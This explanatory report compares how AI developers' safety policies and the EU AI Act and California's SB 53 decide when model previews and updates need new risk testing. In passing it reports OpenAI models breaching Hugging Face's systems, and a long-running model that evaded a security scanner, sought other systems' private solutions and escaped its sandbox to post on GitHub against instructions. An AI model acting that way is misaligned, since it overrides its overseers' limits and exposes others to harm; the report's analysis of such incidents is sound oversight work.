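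OpenAI starts with automated tests because it now releases better models more often. Advances in reasoning can add new abilities with less training than before. Starting with automated tests makes sense at that pace, but the process is weaker at an earlier step, when OpenAI decides whether an update needs those tests at all. Staff might miss an unexpected jump in capability if they haven't tested for it. General benchmarks that take little effort to run would help, but the framework doesn't require OpenAI to run them on every update.

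An update to a model that has reached OpenAI's High threshold may need no new assessment if OpenAI has already written a Safeguards Report for the earlier model and the update stays below the Critical threshold. That is fine if the safeguards work equally well on the new version. OpenAI would have to reconsider if a change made the old report inapplicable, but OpenAI itself decides whether that has happened.

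The framework has no separate rule for previews, so calling a frontier model a "research preview" wouldn't exempt it from testing. Publication has a different trigger. OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments", which fits its practice of writing system cards for big launches. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post by an outside critic, calls the structure more sensible than the previous version's but argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

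### After the Hugging Face incident

Most of OpenAI's triggers for new tests concern releases, but the company reconsidered its framework because of an incident during testing. In July 2026, its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations.

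On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and the framework doesn't specify any. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, described a partial halt. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run remained on hold. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security rules, but the post didn't state whether those rules were the safeguards the framework requires.

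OpenAI also introduced triggers that apply well before release. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as one it calls Sol, and every use of Astra with tools. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. The company estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computation it covers.

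OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to include these safeguards, but it doesn't appear to have published a new version by late November. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the three-stage safeguards OpenAI announced that month, describes training without internet access and a system that can stop research models' output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures help contain a model during development, a separate problem from deciding when an update needs new capability evaluations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with the company's legal duties.

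### Google DeepMind's first release and later versions

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, is the clearest of the three about whether testing comes before release. Google carries out a "critical capability assessment" before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. This compares the model with thresholds for dangerous abilities, mainly through "early warning evaluations" designed to show that a model is approaching one. In the September 2025 version, the corresponding sentence had "for the first external deployment" instead of "prior to" it, which left the timing less clear.

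For a later version of the same model, Google starts with a lighter check called a material capability change assessment. Staff assess various checkpoints at the end of a post-training run, using information such as the model's origin, size and results on general benchmarks. They compare each one with the last checkpoint that had a full assessment, so small gains can add up across versions, as they did under Anthropic's old rule. Google may also run lightweight versions of its early warning evaluations, but it doesn't promise to.

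A model then needs a new full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and Google believes that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. A model that improves greatly but is still far from every threshold may therefore not need one. To allow for progress between full assessments, Google sets "alert thresholds" below the dangerous level, and it may lower them or test more often if models are improving too quickly.

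Google is also the only one of the three whose trigger includes an exemption that could apply to some previews. It may skip the full assessment for a low-risk external deployment, for example to a small number of trusted testers, if the "appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable even assuming the model has reached a threshold. The exemption depends on risk, not on whether a release is labeled "experimental". Google could hardly use it for a release as wide as Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

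*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April version of the framework, considers that version an improvement overall but calls its governance section thin and criticises it for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. The trigger for updates is an example, since Google both measures the change and decides whether its earlier reasoning still holds.

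### The triggers compared

| Policy | What starts a fuller assessment | Lighter check | Point of comparison | Treatment of previews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 to February 2026 | Fourfold effective compute, six months of accumulated improvements, or the Responsible Scaling Officer's decision | Preliminary assessment with automated tests | Last model with comprehensive tests | No separate rule |
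| Anthropic, July 2026 version | Risk Report every three to six months; separate analysis of a "significantly more capable" model | None specified | All models with publicly analysed catastrophic risks | No separate rule |
| OpenAI, since April 2025 | Plausible chance of reaching a threshold that no Safeguards Report deals with | Scalable Evaluations, once the framework applies | Thresholds and existing reports | No separate rule |
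| Google DeepMind, since April 2026 | First external deployment; later, a gain that could undermine the case for acceptable risk | Material capability change assessment | Last checkpoint with a full assessment | Possible exemption for low-risk releases, such as to a few trusted testers |

### One update under each policy

Suppose a developer gives an existing model three more months of post-training and a new tool for browsing the web, without changing the base model. Its score on a test of hacking skill rises from 40% to 46%, a relative increase of 15%.

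Under Anthropic's old policy, three months of improvements would not be enough to require new tests. But if another three months of improvements had already accumulated since the last comprehensive tests, the total would be six months and Anthropic would have to test again. The answer is less certain under the effective compute measure. If quadrupling the training computation adds 10 points to this hacking test, a gain of 6 points means a factor of about 2.3, which is too little. If quadrupling adds only 4 points, the same gain means a factor of 8, which is enough. But Anthropic defined the measure for pretrained models, and it had no formal threshold for cyberattacks. It had only promised to assess them on an ongoing basis, before or after release, so the officer would probably have had to decide.

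Anthropic's current policy still has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. The hacking score would count only as a sign that the model had become more capable in general, and a 6-point gain on one test is unlikely to make it "significantly more capable" than everything Anthropic has analysed. If the model was still in public use on the next coverage date, the next Risk Report would include it, perhaps grouped with similar models. The policy doesn't require a system card for an update, though Anthropic might well publish one at launch.

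For OpenAI, the answer depends mostly on where the predecessor stood relative to the High threshold for cybersecurity. If it was far below, the footnote on fine-tuned models suggests that nothing more is necessary. If it was just below, a 6-point gain could plausibly put the new version over the threshold, and OpenAI would have to run its automated tests before release. If the predecessor was already High, the browsing tool might matter more than the score, because a model that can read and act on websites may give attackers new opportunities. The Safety Advisory Group would have to decide whether the old Safeguards Report was still adequate.

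Google would make its lighter assessment at the end of the post-training run. It might not see the hacking result then, because general benchmarks don't necessarily include a hacking test and the lightweight early warning evaluations are optional. The browsing tool might not count as new, because Google tries to test models with the kinds of tools people are likely to add, so its earlier full assessment could already have included web access. If Google did see the hacking gain, it would need a new full assessment only if the model was now close enough to a threshold to cast doubt on the earlier conclusion.

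None of the current policies clearly requires a full new assessment of this update before release. That may be right for a weak model with a modest gain. For a model near a threshold, OpenAI's and Google's rules can require more tests, but only if staff correctly judge how close it is, and they may base that judgment on old results.

Fixed numbers have faults too, as Anthropic found when its three-month interval encouraged hurried testing, but they make it possible to see when a company has missed a deadline. About once a year, Anthropic now commissions an outside review of whether it has followed its main procedures. The reviewers can check whether a Risk Report came out within six months, but Anthropic limits the review to procedure, so they aren't asked to decide whether an update was "significantly more capable".

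## What does the law require for previews and updates?

Two laws, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, now apply to previews and updates of the most advanced models. Neither has a separate rule for previews. The AI Act requires developers to assess a model's risks before releasing it and to keep assessing them as the model changes, while SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish an account of what they have done. Developers can't drop these requirements the way Anthropic dropped its own fourfold rule in February 2026.

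### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

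A voluntary Code of Practice sets out the details of testing. Independent experts drafted the part on safety, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. A developer that doesn't sign the Code must still obey the Act, and must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

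The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes a first year of leniency toward companies that had signed the Code but not yet implemented all of it. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

Under the Code, a full risk assessment has four steps. The developer identifies the severe risks a model could pose, analyses each one, decides whether the risks are acceptable and, if they aren't, adds protections and starts again. Every signatory has to consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. The developer has to complete this process before placing a model on the market. It also has to run lighter tests, such as automated ones, throughout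 the model's life, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in its safety framework. A trigger might be a period of time, an amount of training, a new tool or access for more users.

The Code gives 20 business days, about four weeks, as an example of a minimum time for testing, so a developer could justify less time for a familiar test. Teams can also work on different risks during the same four weeks. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year, or one about every ten weeks, so it could have fitted four weeks of testing into that schedule. A developer that wanted to release a major update every two weeks would have much more trouble.

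### A preview is usually a first release

A developer places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even if it charges nothing. The European Commission's examples include access for programmers, a cloud service, a mobile app and a chatbot on a website. The Commission lists no exception for models labelled "preview" or "experimental" and sets no minimum number of users.

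The Act excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping, but only until the models are on the market. Calling a release a "research preview" therefore wouldn't exclude the model if customers were already using it. A trial in which a few outsiders test the model but don't use it for their own work is harder to classify, and the Commission wants such cases assessed individually.

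Where people can use the preview also matters. The law firm Orrick, in *EU Commission* (2025), observes that the final guidelines tie every example to the European market, so a preview available only in the United States wouldn't count as being on the market. Orrick adds that the guidelines barely explain which duties apply during development, although the Commission had said that its AI Office, which supervises these models, would clarify this. The Commission also counts some unreleased models as being on the market, such as one that a company uses only internally, for work essential to a product or service it provides to others.

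The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after pre-training starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. If a company releases a preview in March and a production version in June, both are versions of one model, and the full assessment is due before the March release. In 2025 Google planned to publish test results for Gemini 2.5 Pro only when the production version came out. Under the Code, Google would have to send the AI Office a report on the model by the time of the experimental release.

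A developer acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it immediately sends an interim version that includes its reasons for accepting the risks. The developer still has to finish the assessment before release.

Treating all versions as one model may also give some developers more time to comply. A company that updates a model that was on the market before August 2025 could argue that the new version is still the old model, so the company has until August 2027. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

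### Which updates need a full assessment

An update doesn't automatically need the full assessment that comes before a first release, because it isn't a new model. Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons for accepting the model's risks no longer hold or are materially weaker.

The Code's examples of such grounds include a material change in the model's capabilities, its propensities or the resources it can use. Further post-training, additional tools and more computation per answer can all cause such a change. A developer may also have to reassess the model if people start using it very differently, if it or a similar model is involved in a serious incident or near miss, or if better test methods cast doubt on the old results. Each report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's reasoning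 would fail, and the developer must act if one of them occurs.

The Code doesn't mention changes to the system prompt, but its list isn't exhaustive. A new prompt that made a model much more willing to deceive people would change its propensities, even if its weights stayed the same. Developers have to include the system prompt in their reports, so the AI Office would at least know what the earlier instructions were.

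The developer's deadline depends on whether it caused the change. If outside researchers publish a better hacking test, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" to update its report. If the developer deliberately changes the model and the change calls for a new report, it must complete the full assessment and the report before releasing the new version. The distinction is sensible because a developer controls when it releases an update, but not when an incident occurs or outside researchers make a discovery. If it could test an update after release, users would be exposed to the effects of the change before the developer had assessed them.

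A developer doing a full assessment can reuse any part of an earlier one that is still appropriate. For example, if new training was meant to make a model better at spreadsheets, the developer might keep the results of a long laboratory study and run a few quick biology tests to check that nothing relevant had changed.

The Code doesn't define "materially". On a plain reading, a material gain in capability calls for a full assessment even if the model is still far below every danger threshold. That would be stricter than Google DeepMind's policy, under which such a model may not need a new full assessment. A developer could argue that a gain so far from the thresholds doesn't weaken its reasons for accepting the risks. Either way, the developer makes the first judgement, though the lighter tests at trigger points should give it some evidence. OpenAI's framework doesn't require any tests at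 the equivalent step.

The Code might also cover harms that company policies leave out, such as the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Signatories must consider public mental health, among other matters, when they look for risks, and the number of users is one factor that can make a risk systemic. But a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker chatbots can also flatter people. It is therefore uncertain whether a similar update would require a full assessment.

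For its most capable models on the market, a developer also has to send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will come out in less than a month, or if the model is similar enough to one already accepted as safe.

The rules are looser when a different company modifies the model. The European Commission generally treats that company as responsible for a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵ operations, far more than most fine-tuning needs. This threshold doesn't apply to the original developer's own updates, however small.

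### Comparing an update with a safe reference model

Many updates are much like their predecessors, and the European Commission's Code reduces some duties for them. Appendix 2 allows a developer to compare a new version with a "safe reference model", often an earlier version of its own model. If the new version is "similarly safe or safer" on a particular risk, the developer can leave out some of the work for that risk. METR's (2025) example framework for the Code, which any developer can copy, includes a section on these comparisons.

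A safe reference model has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer has put it through a full assessment and found the risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received the report. A model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 also qualifies.
2. The developer knows enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models.
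3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The exception for older models is generous. The experts who drafted the safety chapter named Gemini 2.5 Pro as one of the most advanced models on the EU market, so it could meet the first condition without ever having been assessed under the Code. The exception probably exists because no model had been through the Code's process when the Code came out, so developers would otherwise have had no reference model. But an older model may serve as a reference mainly because nobody has found a serious problem with it, which is weaker evidence than a thorough test.

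The new version also has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new version could cause the harm.
2. Its scores on light, up-to-date benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The benchmarks have to cover both general capabilities and those specific to the risk. Developers can disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
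3. There are no known differences in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk by a material amount, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that it has increased.

Benchmark scores alone therefore aren't enough. An update with the same scores as its predecessor but much weaker refusals would fail the third condition. The developer also has to leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and anything it doesn't know about the reference model.

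The requirements drop most for outside testing. Signatories normally have to use qualified independent evaluators before release, unless they have searched early enough and found none. A similarly safe model needs no outside evaluation for the risk in question. After release, the developer also doesn't have to give independent evaluators free access to the model's strongest version and the version with the fewest safeguards. It doesn't have to publish a summary of its report. If the model is similarly safe for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates.

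The developer still has to identify risks, run the benchmarks and explain to the AI Office how the new version meets each condition. The Code has no general exemption from the developer's own evaluations, but it refers to "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment. It is therefore less clear about how much internal testing a developer can leave out than about the exemption from outside testing.

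A reference model can lose its status, for example if someone discovers that it helps with an attack the original tests missed. The developer then has six months to find another suitable reference or do the work it skipped on the newer model. Appendix 2 doesn't require it to withdraw the newer model in the meantime. But if the reference model lost its status because of a serious incident, the developer may have to act sooner, because an incident with a similar model is one of the grounds for updating a report under Measure 7.6. If the developer concludes that the newer model's risks are unacceptable, it has to restrict, fix or withdraw the model before going on.

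### An update that is similar for one risk and not another

Suppose a developer post-trains a model further and compares the result with its predecessor, which is a safe reference model for every risk. Each score has a two-point margin of error. The general ability and biology scores stay within that margin, but the cyber score rises by seven points.

| Risk | General ability | Test for this risk | Scores similar enough? | Outside evaluation needed? |
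|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 78 → 79 | 61 → 60 | Yes | No, if the other conditions hold |
| Cyberattacks | 78 → 79 | 45 → 52 | No, unless the gain is minor and adds no material risk | Yes, unless the developer can justify that exception |

The developer could release this update without an outside biology evaluation, but it would probably need outside experts to test the model's hacking ability. The developer might argue that a seven-point gain is minor. That argument would be more persuasive if the newly solved tasks were easy enough for any security student, and much less persuasive if the predecessor was already close to a danger threshold. The update also loses the exemption from six-monthly reports, because that exemption requires similarity for every identified risk.

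The cyber result could affect a third risk, loss of control. Even if the scores on tests for that risk hadn't changed, the developer would know that the new version was better at hacking, which may make it easier for the model to get out of a sandbox. The developer would struggle to call this unforeseeable after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing in July 2026. If general capabilities had risen by seven points instead, the update could have failed the comparison for every risk, because each comparison includes them.

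The size of the test also matters a great deal. If the cyber test has 200 independent tasks and the developer runs each model once, the 95% margin of error for the difference between scores of 45% and 52% is about ten points, so the seven-point gain could be chance. With 1,000 tasks, the margin falls to about four points, and the same gain would be fairly strong evidence of a real improvement. A developer that wanted to avoid outside testing might therefore prefer a small test. The Code discourages this by allowing only a "negligible" margin of error and requiring a safety margin for uncertainty, but it gives no number for either.

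### Whether an exempted model can be the next reference

Suppose model A had a full assessment with outside evaluators, and its successor, B, was similar enough for the developer to skip the outside evaluation. The developer now wants to release C and compare it with B. If the Code allows this, each version needs to resemble only the one before it, and small gains could add up across a long series.

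Appendix 2 doesn't explicitly settle the matter. A reference model that came out after the Code must have "completed the full" assessment. A developer could argue that B did, because the exemption from outside evaluation is part of the Code and the developer did everything the Code required. "Full" might only distinguish the four-step process from the lighter tests that developers run between assessments.

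But the rules for a reference that loses its status suggest the opposite. If A loses its status and the developer finds no replacement, the developer must complete the parts of B's full assessment that were exempted or reduced. This implies that B's assessment was incomplete until then, so the developer would have to either compare C with A or finish B's assessment first.

The stricter reading fits the text better. Signatories also agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and a long series of exemptions would work against that purpose. Under the looser reading, such a series could begin with a model from before July 2025 and continue for several versions without any outside evaluation. The AI Office could settle the question with a sentence of guidance.

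### California's duty to publish

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. The total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. If a developer used 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training and 2 × 10²⁵ for updates, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the updates would bring the model under the law.

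SB 53's definition also differs from the one OpenAI used in 2025, when it called GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model" because the company had stronger models. Under SB 53, a model above the computation threshold is a frontier model even if its developer has a better one.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The basic report covers details such as the intended uses, the release date and any restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and how much outsiders took part. A system card can serve as the report. If Google released a model above the threshold today and published its card 22 days later, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it would break the rule on timing.

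The law requires large developers to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it, but they decide which tests it contains. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill, which took the same approach, called it "light-touch" and noted that the bill prescribed no particular standards for developers' safety plans. If a company's framework requires no new assessment for a modest update, the company could publish a report with no new test results and still comply.

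SB 53 makes company promises enforceable. A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. If OpenAI's framework requires automated tests for a certain update, for example, OpenAI now risks a penalty if it skips them. The drawback is that a precise framework exposes a company to more legal risk than a vague one. Developers can also change their frameworks, but they must publish any material change and a justification for it within 30 days.

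For previews, the important term is "deploy", which means making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The law excludes access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could reasonably rely on this exclusion for a few dozen testers. It would have a much weaker case for a preview that millions of people use for their own work, even if the company also collected their feedback. Limiting access isn't enough to avoid the duty, because an approved customer that uses a restricted preview in its business is also a third party.

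The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer has to describe in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to require a new report. From 2027, a state department will review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year. The National Law Review expects these reviews to change the law's scope over time. But the department doesn't have to review "substantially modified", so companies will still mostly decide which updates need a new report unless the legislature or a court intervenes.

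SB 53 also covers a narrower range of harms than the European rules. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, so an update that harmed many users separately wouldn't qualify.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

An early dispute under SB 53 concerned a model that had been tested and had a system card. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers, in February 2026 and treated it as the first to reach its High threshold for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The group said the framework required extra safeguards at that level to prevent a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety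 research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the model's system card. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive test for this and had relied on indirect evaluations and its staff's judgement. The Midas Project answered that a less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

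Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the framework ambiguous. If he was right, OpenAI's explanation in the system card amounted to a change to the framework, which OpenAI should have made openly and justified. SB 53's protection for reasonable statements made in good faith doesn't cover a failure to comply with a framework. If the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI has a better defence, though it wrote the wording and could have clarified it before the release.

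The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. The complaint shows how much compliance can depend on a few words in a company's own document. It doesn't concern the definition of "substantially modified", because OpenAI had published a report, but a dispute about an untested update would probably also depend on wording, such as whether a gain was "significant" or a risk "plausible".

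### Other states and the federal government

A developer that complies with SB 53 must still meet any requirements that apply to it under other laws, such as New York's RAISE Act or Illinois' SB 315. A federal statute could have a larger effect, because SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. California may also accept a federal standard in place of its own rules for reporting serious incidents, but not in place of the report due at release. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. A developer that ignored it and released an untested preview might damage its reputation, but a regulator couldn't fine it under the accord.

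## Why might an update need less testing than a new model?

The EU Code lets a developer skip outside testing for an update that closely resembles its predecessor, and OpenAI's policy ordinarily requires no extra safety measures when the company fine-tunes a model that was below the policy's High threshold. Supporters of such rules make seven main arguments. Most are decent reasons to test an update less than a new model, but they give little support to skipping tests altogether, and some don't apply to previews.

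### A similar model is already available

If people can already use a model that could help them do harm, another model with the same abilities may add little danger. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) develops this argument for models with published weights. It defines marginal risk as the extent to which such a model increases the likelihood of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers put marginal risk at the centre of their decisions. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, recommends simplified evaluation for models well below the frontier.

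Marginal risk is usually the right basis for a release decision, because it is the part of the risk that the decision changes. But a developer should measure it in absolute terms rather than as a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

But someone has to establish that the two models are similar. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven common kinds of misuse and found that earlier studies didn't clearly assess marginal risk for most of them. They found that the risk was low in some cases, but for several others they concluded only that the research was insufficient. A developer that claims a low marginal risk for its update therefore has to test the claim by comparing the update with something.

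A second model can also add risk even if it is no more capable than the first. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists three conditions under which the second model wouldn't help attackers: attackers know about the first model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. The paper suggests that the first two are questionable and the third is unlikely. The added risk is clearer for accidents, because a second chatbot that gives bad health advice may reach people who never used the first. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. A forum post, *Marginal risk is BS*, makes a similar point with a virus laboratory so badly secured that it has a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. Other badly secured laboratories wouldn't reduce that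 chance.

These objections are much weaker when an update replaces its predecessor. If the developer withdraws the old version, mostly the same people use the new one, and attackers don't gain a second model. The argument from marginal risk therefore applies better to updates than to additional models, although small increases in risk could still add up over a series of updates.

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety policies in October 2025 referred to marginal risk relative to competitors. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but it must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. This permission covers only safeguards and doesn't excuse OpenAI from measuring what its own model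 can do.

### Small changes in training

A developer that trains a model a little further usually expects it to become a little better. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* applies a similar idea to AI progress as a whole. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden leap, which is partly why it initially held back GPT-2. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. If that is right, much of what testers learned about the previous model should still be true of the update, so they can concentrate on what changed.

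But progress can be gradual over several years and still include a sharp jump between two versions. OpenAI seems to accept this. The same essay calls lessons from earlier models or different training methods "useful but not definitive" for future systems, and the company's safety policy covers incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability.

The amount of training is also a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) describes the company's largest model yet, which it produced by scaling up pre-training. Compared with GPT-4o, GPT-4.5's score for avoiding unsafe answers on a standard refusal test rose only from 98% to 99%, and its score on an academic jailbreak test fell from 37% to 34%, but its accuracy on questions about people rose from 28% to 78%. A very large change in training barely affected refusals, so a developer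 can't infer how much refusals have changed from how much the training has changed, although this doesn't prove that a small change in training can affect refusals a lot.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents that change over time, warns that fine-tuning a model for one narrow task may alter what it refuses to do on other tasks. Another survey, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), notes that what a system remembers from earlier tasks can also change its behaviour, even if its weights stay the same.

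An updated model's similarity to its predecessor is a better reason to reuse parts of the old evaluation than to reuse its conclusions. According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), evaluators can often keep their task definitions, scoring methods and evidence about unchanged parts of a system, but claims about a model's answers need new evidence when the model changes materially. How much they should retest depends partly on the stakes and on how opaque the change is. Another month of reinforcement learning is more opaque than a new system prompt, for example, because evaluators can read the prompt's instructions but can't read the effects of the training from the weights.

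### Learning from use

Some problems appear only when people use a model for real work. OpenAI responds with what it calls "iterative deployment", releasing systems in steps so that it can learn about misuse and safety, people can adapt, and more people can benefit. OpenAI says that people who expected gradual progress saw ChatGPT's release as a chance to learn, while those who expected a sudden leap saw it as bad for safety.

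The best evidence for iterative deployment comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company had trained a model to work on its own for very long periods, and its staff began using it under monitoring. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they hit a restriction, but the new one often kept trying. In one case it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on, and deliberately got around a security scanner. Its individual steps could look acceptable even when the whole sequence wasn't, and OpenAI's existing tests had missed the behaviour.

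OpenAI paused the model and turned the failures into new tests. It found that models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in later use. This is stronger evidence than a list of faults found after release, because it suggests that the company could use what it learned to prevent more faults.

This case doesn't support releasing an untested model to the public, because the first users were OpenAI's own employees, access was limited, and the company had already run tests, which it still calls "essential". Developers also learn more about accidents than about misuse when a model is in use, because an employee whose files disappear will complain, while a criminal who gets useful help has good reason not to report it.

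Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised the company's essay for subtly favouring the release of models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The essay doesn't go that far, and it allows for restricting or withholding dangerous systems. Still, he was right to worry about the burden of proof, because staff who want to delay a release have a harder case to make if the company counts each release as a contribution to safety.

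### Withdrawing a bad release

A company that runs a model on its own servers can pause it or restore an older version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day. OpenAI considers the ability to pause or roll back a model a necessary complement to testing. A developer can reasonably put less effort into preventing a mistake that is easy to undo, but only if it notices the mistake soon enough and the harm ends once the model is paused or rolled back.

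OpenAI's long-running model once did something harmless that couldn't be undone. During an internal evaluation, it found a faster way to train a small language model. It had been told to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system, but it got past its sandbox restrictions and posted them on GitHub, a public website for code. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people competing on the same task had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cite it. One of those came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which had found the post during another organisation's evaluation. Closing the post would have been just as ineffective if it had contained a dangerous method.

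Published weights are worse still, because nobody can recall the copies, and Kapoor and colleagues note that users can pass them on against the developer's wishes. A repaired version reaches only people who choose to install it, so the faulty one remains in use. People can also remove a model's safety training, and Tse and colleagues say this may take only a small number of harmful examples. They recommend that before publishing weights, developers test what a skilled attacker could get from the model by fine-tuning it. Developers should also retest the affected parts after any material change in data, training methods or tools.

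A developer can at least delay publishing a model's weights, which can't be undone. Z.ai first gave selected security partners controlled access to GLM-5.3, then opened it to more people through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This is Z.ai's own account, in a framework it helped write, but the order is good.

### Testers' time

Testing an update takes experts' time away from testing new models. If a virologist spends a week retesting a model that has become slightly better at spreadsheets, they can't spend that week on the next flagship model. OpenAI makes a similar argument when it says it prefers automated tests because of the pace of its releases, and Anthropic's trouble with its old three-month testing interval suggests the same problem. OpenAI also plans periodic in-depth studies to check that the automated tests are working.

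Large developers can get more testing time by hiring more people, but they can't quickly increase the number of experts on dangerous pathogens. Giving every update the same share of those experts' time would be wasteful. The harder problem is knowing beforehand which updates need their attention.

Automated comparisons can help. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language models safely, recommends testing each update on a fixed set of requests and on a fresh set. The developer then estimates

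D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)],

where gₜ(x) is the kind of outcome that version t gives for request x, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a human. D is the probability that the kind of outcome differs between the old version and the new one. Suppose a developer runs 2,000 requests and the outcome changes for 30 of them. Its estimate of D is 1.5%, and its experts can start with 30 cases instead of 2,000. Some of the changes may be improvements. The measure also has a serious blind spot: if both versions answer a question about chemistry, but only the new answer is dangerous, D counts the two as the same. The developer therefore has to score the content of the answers as well.

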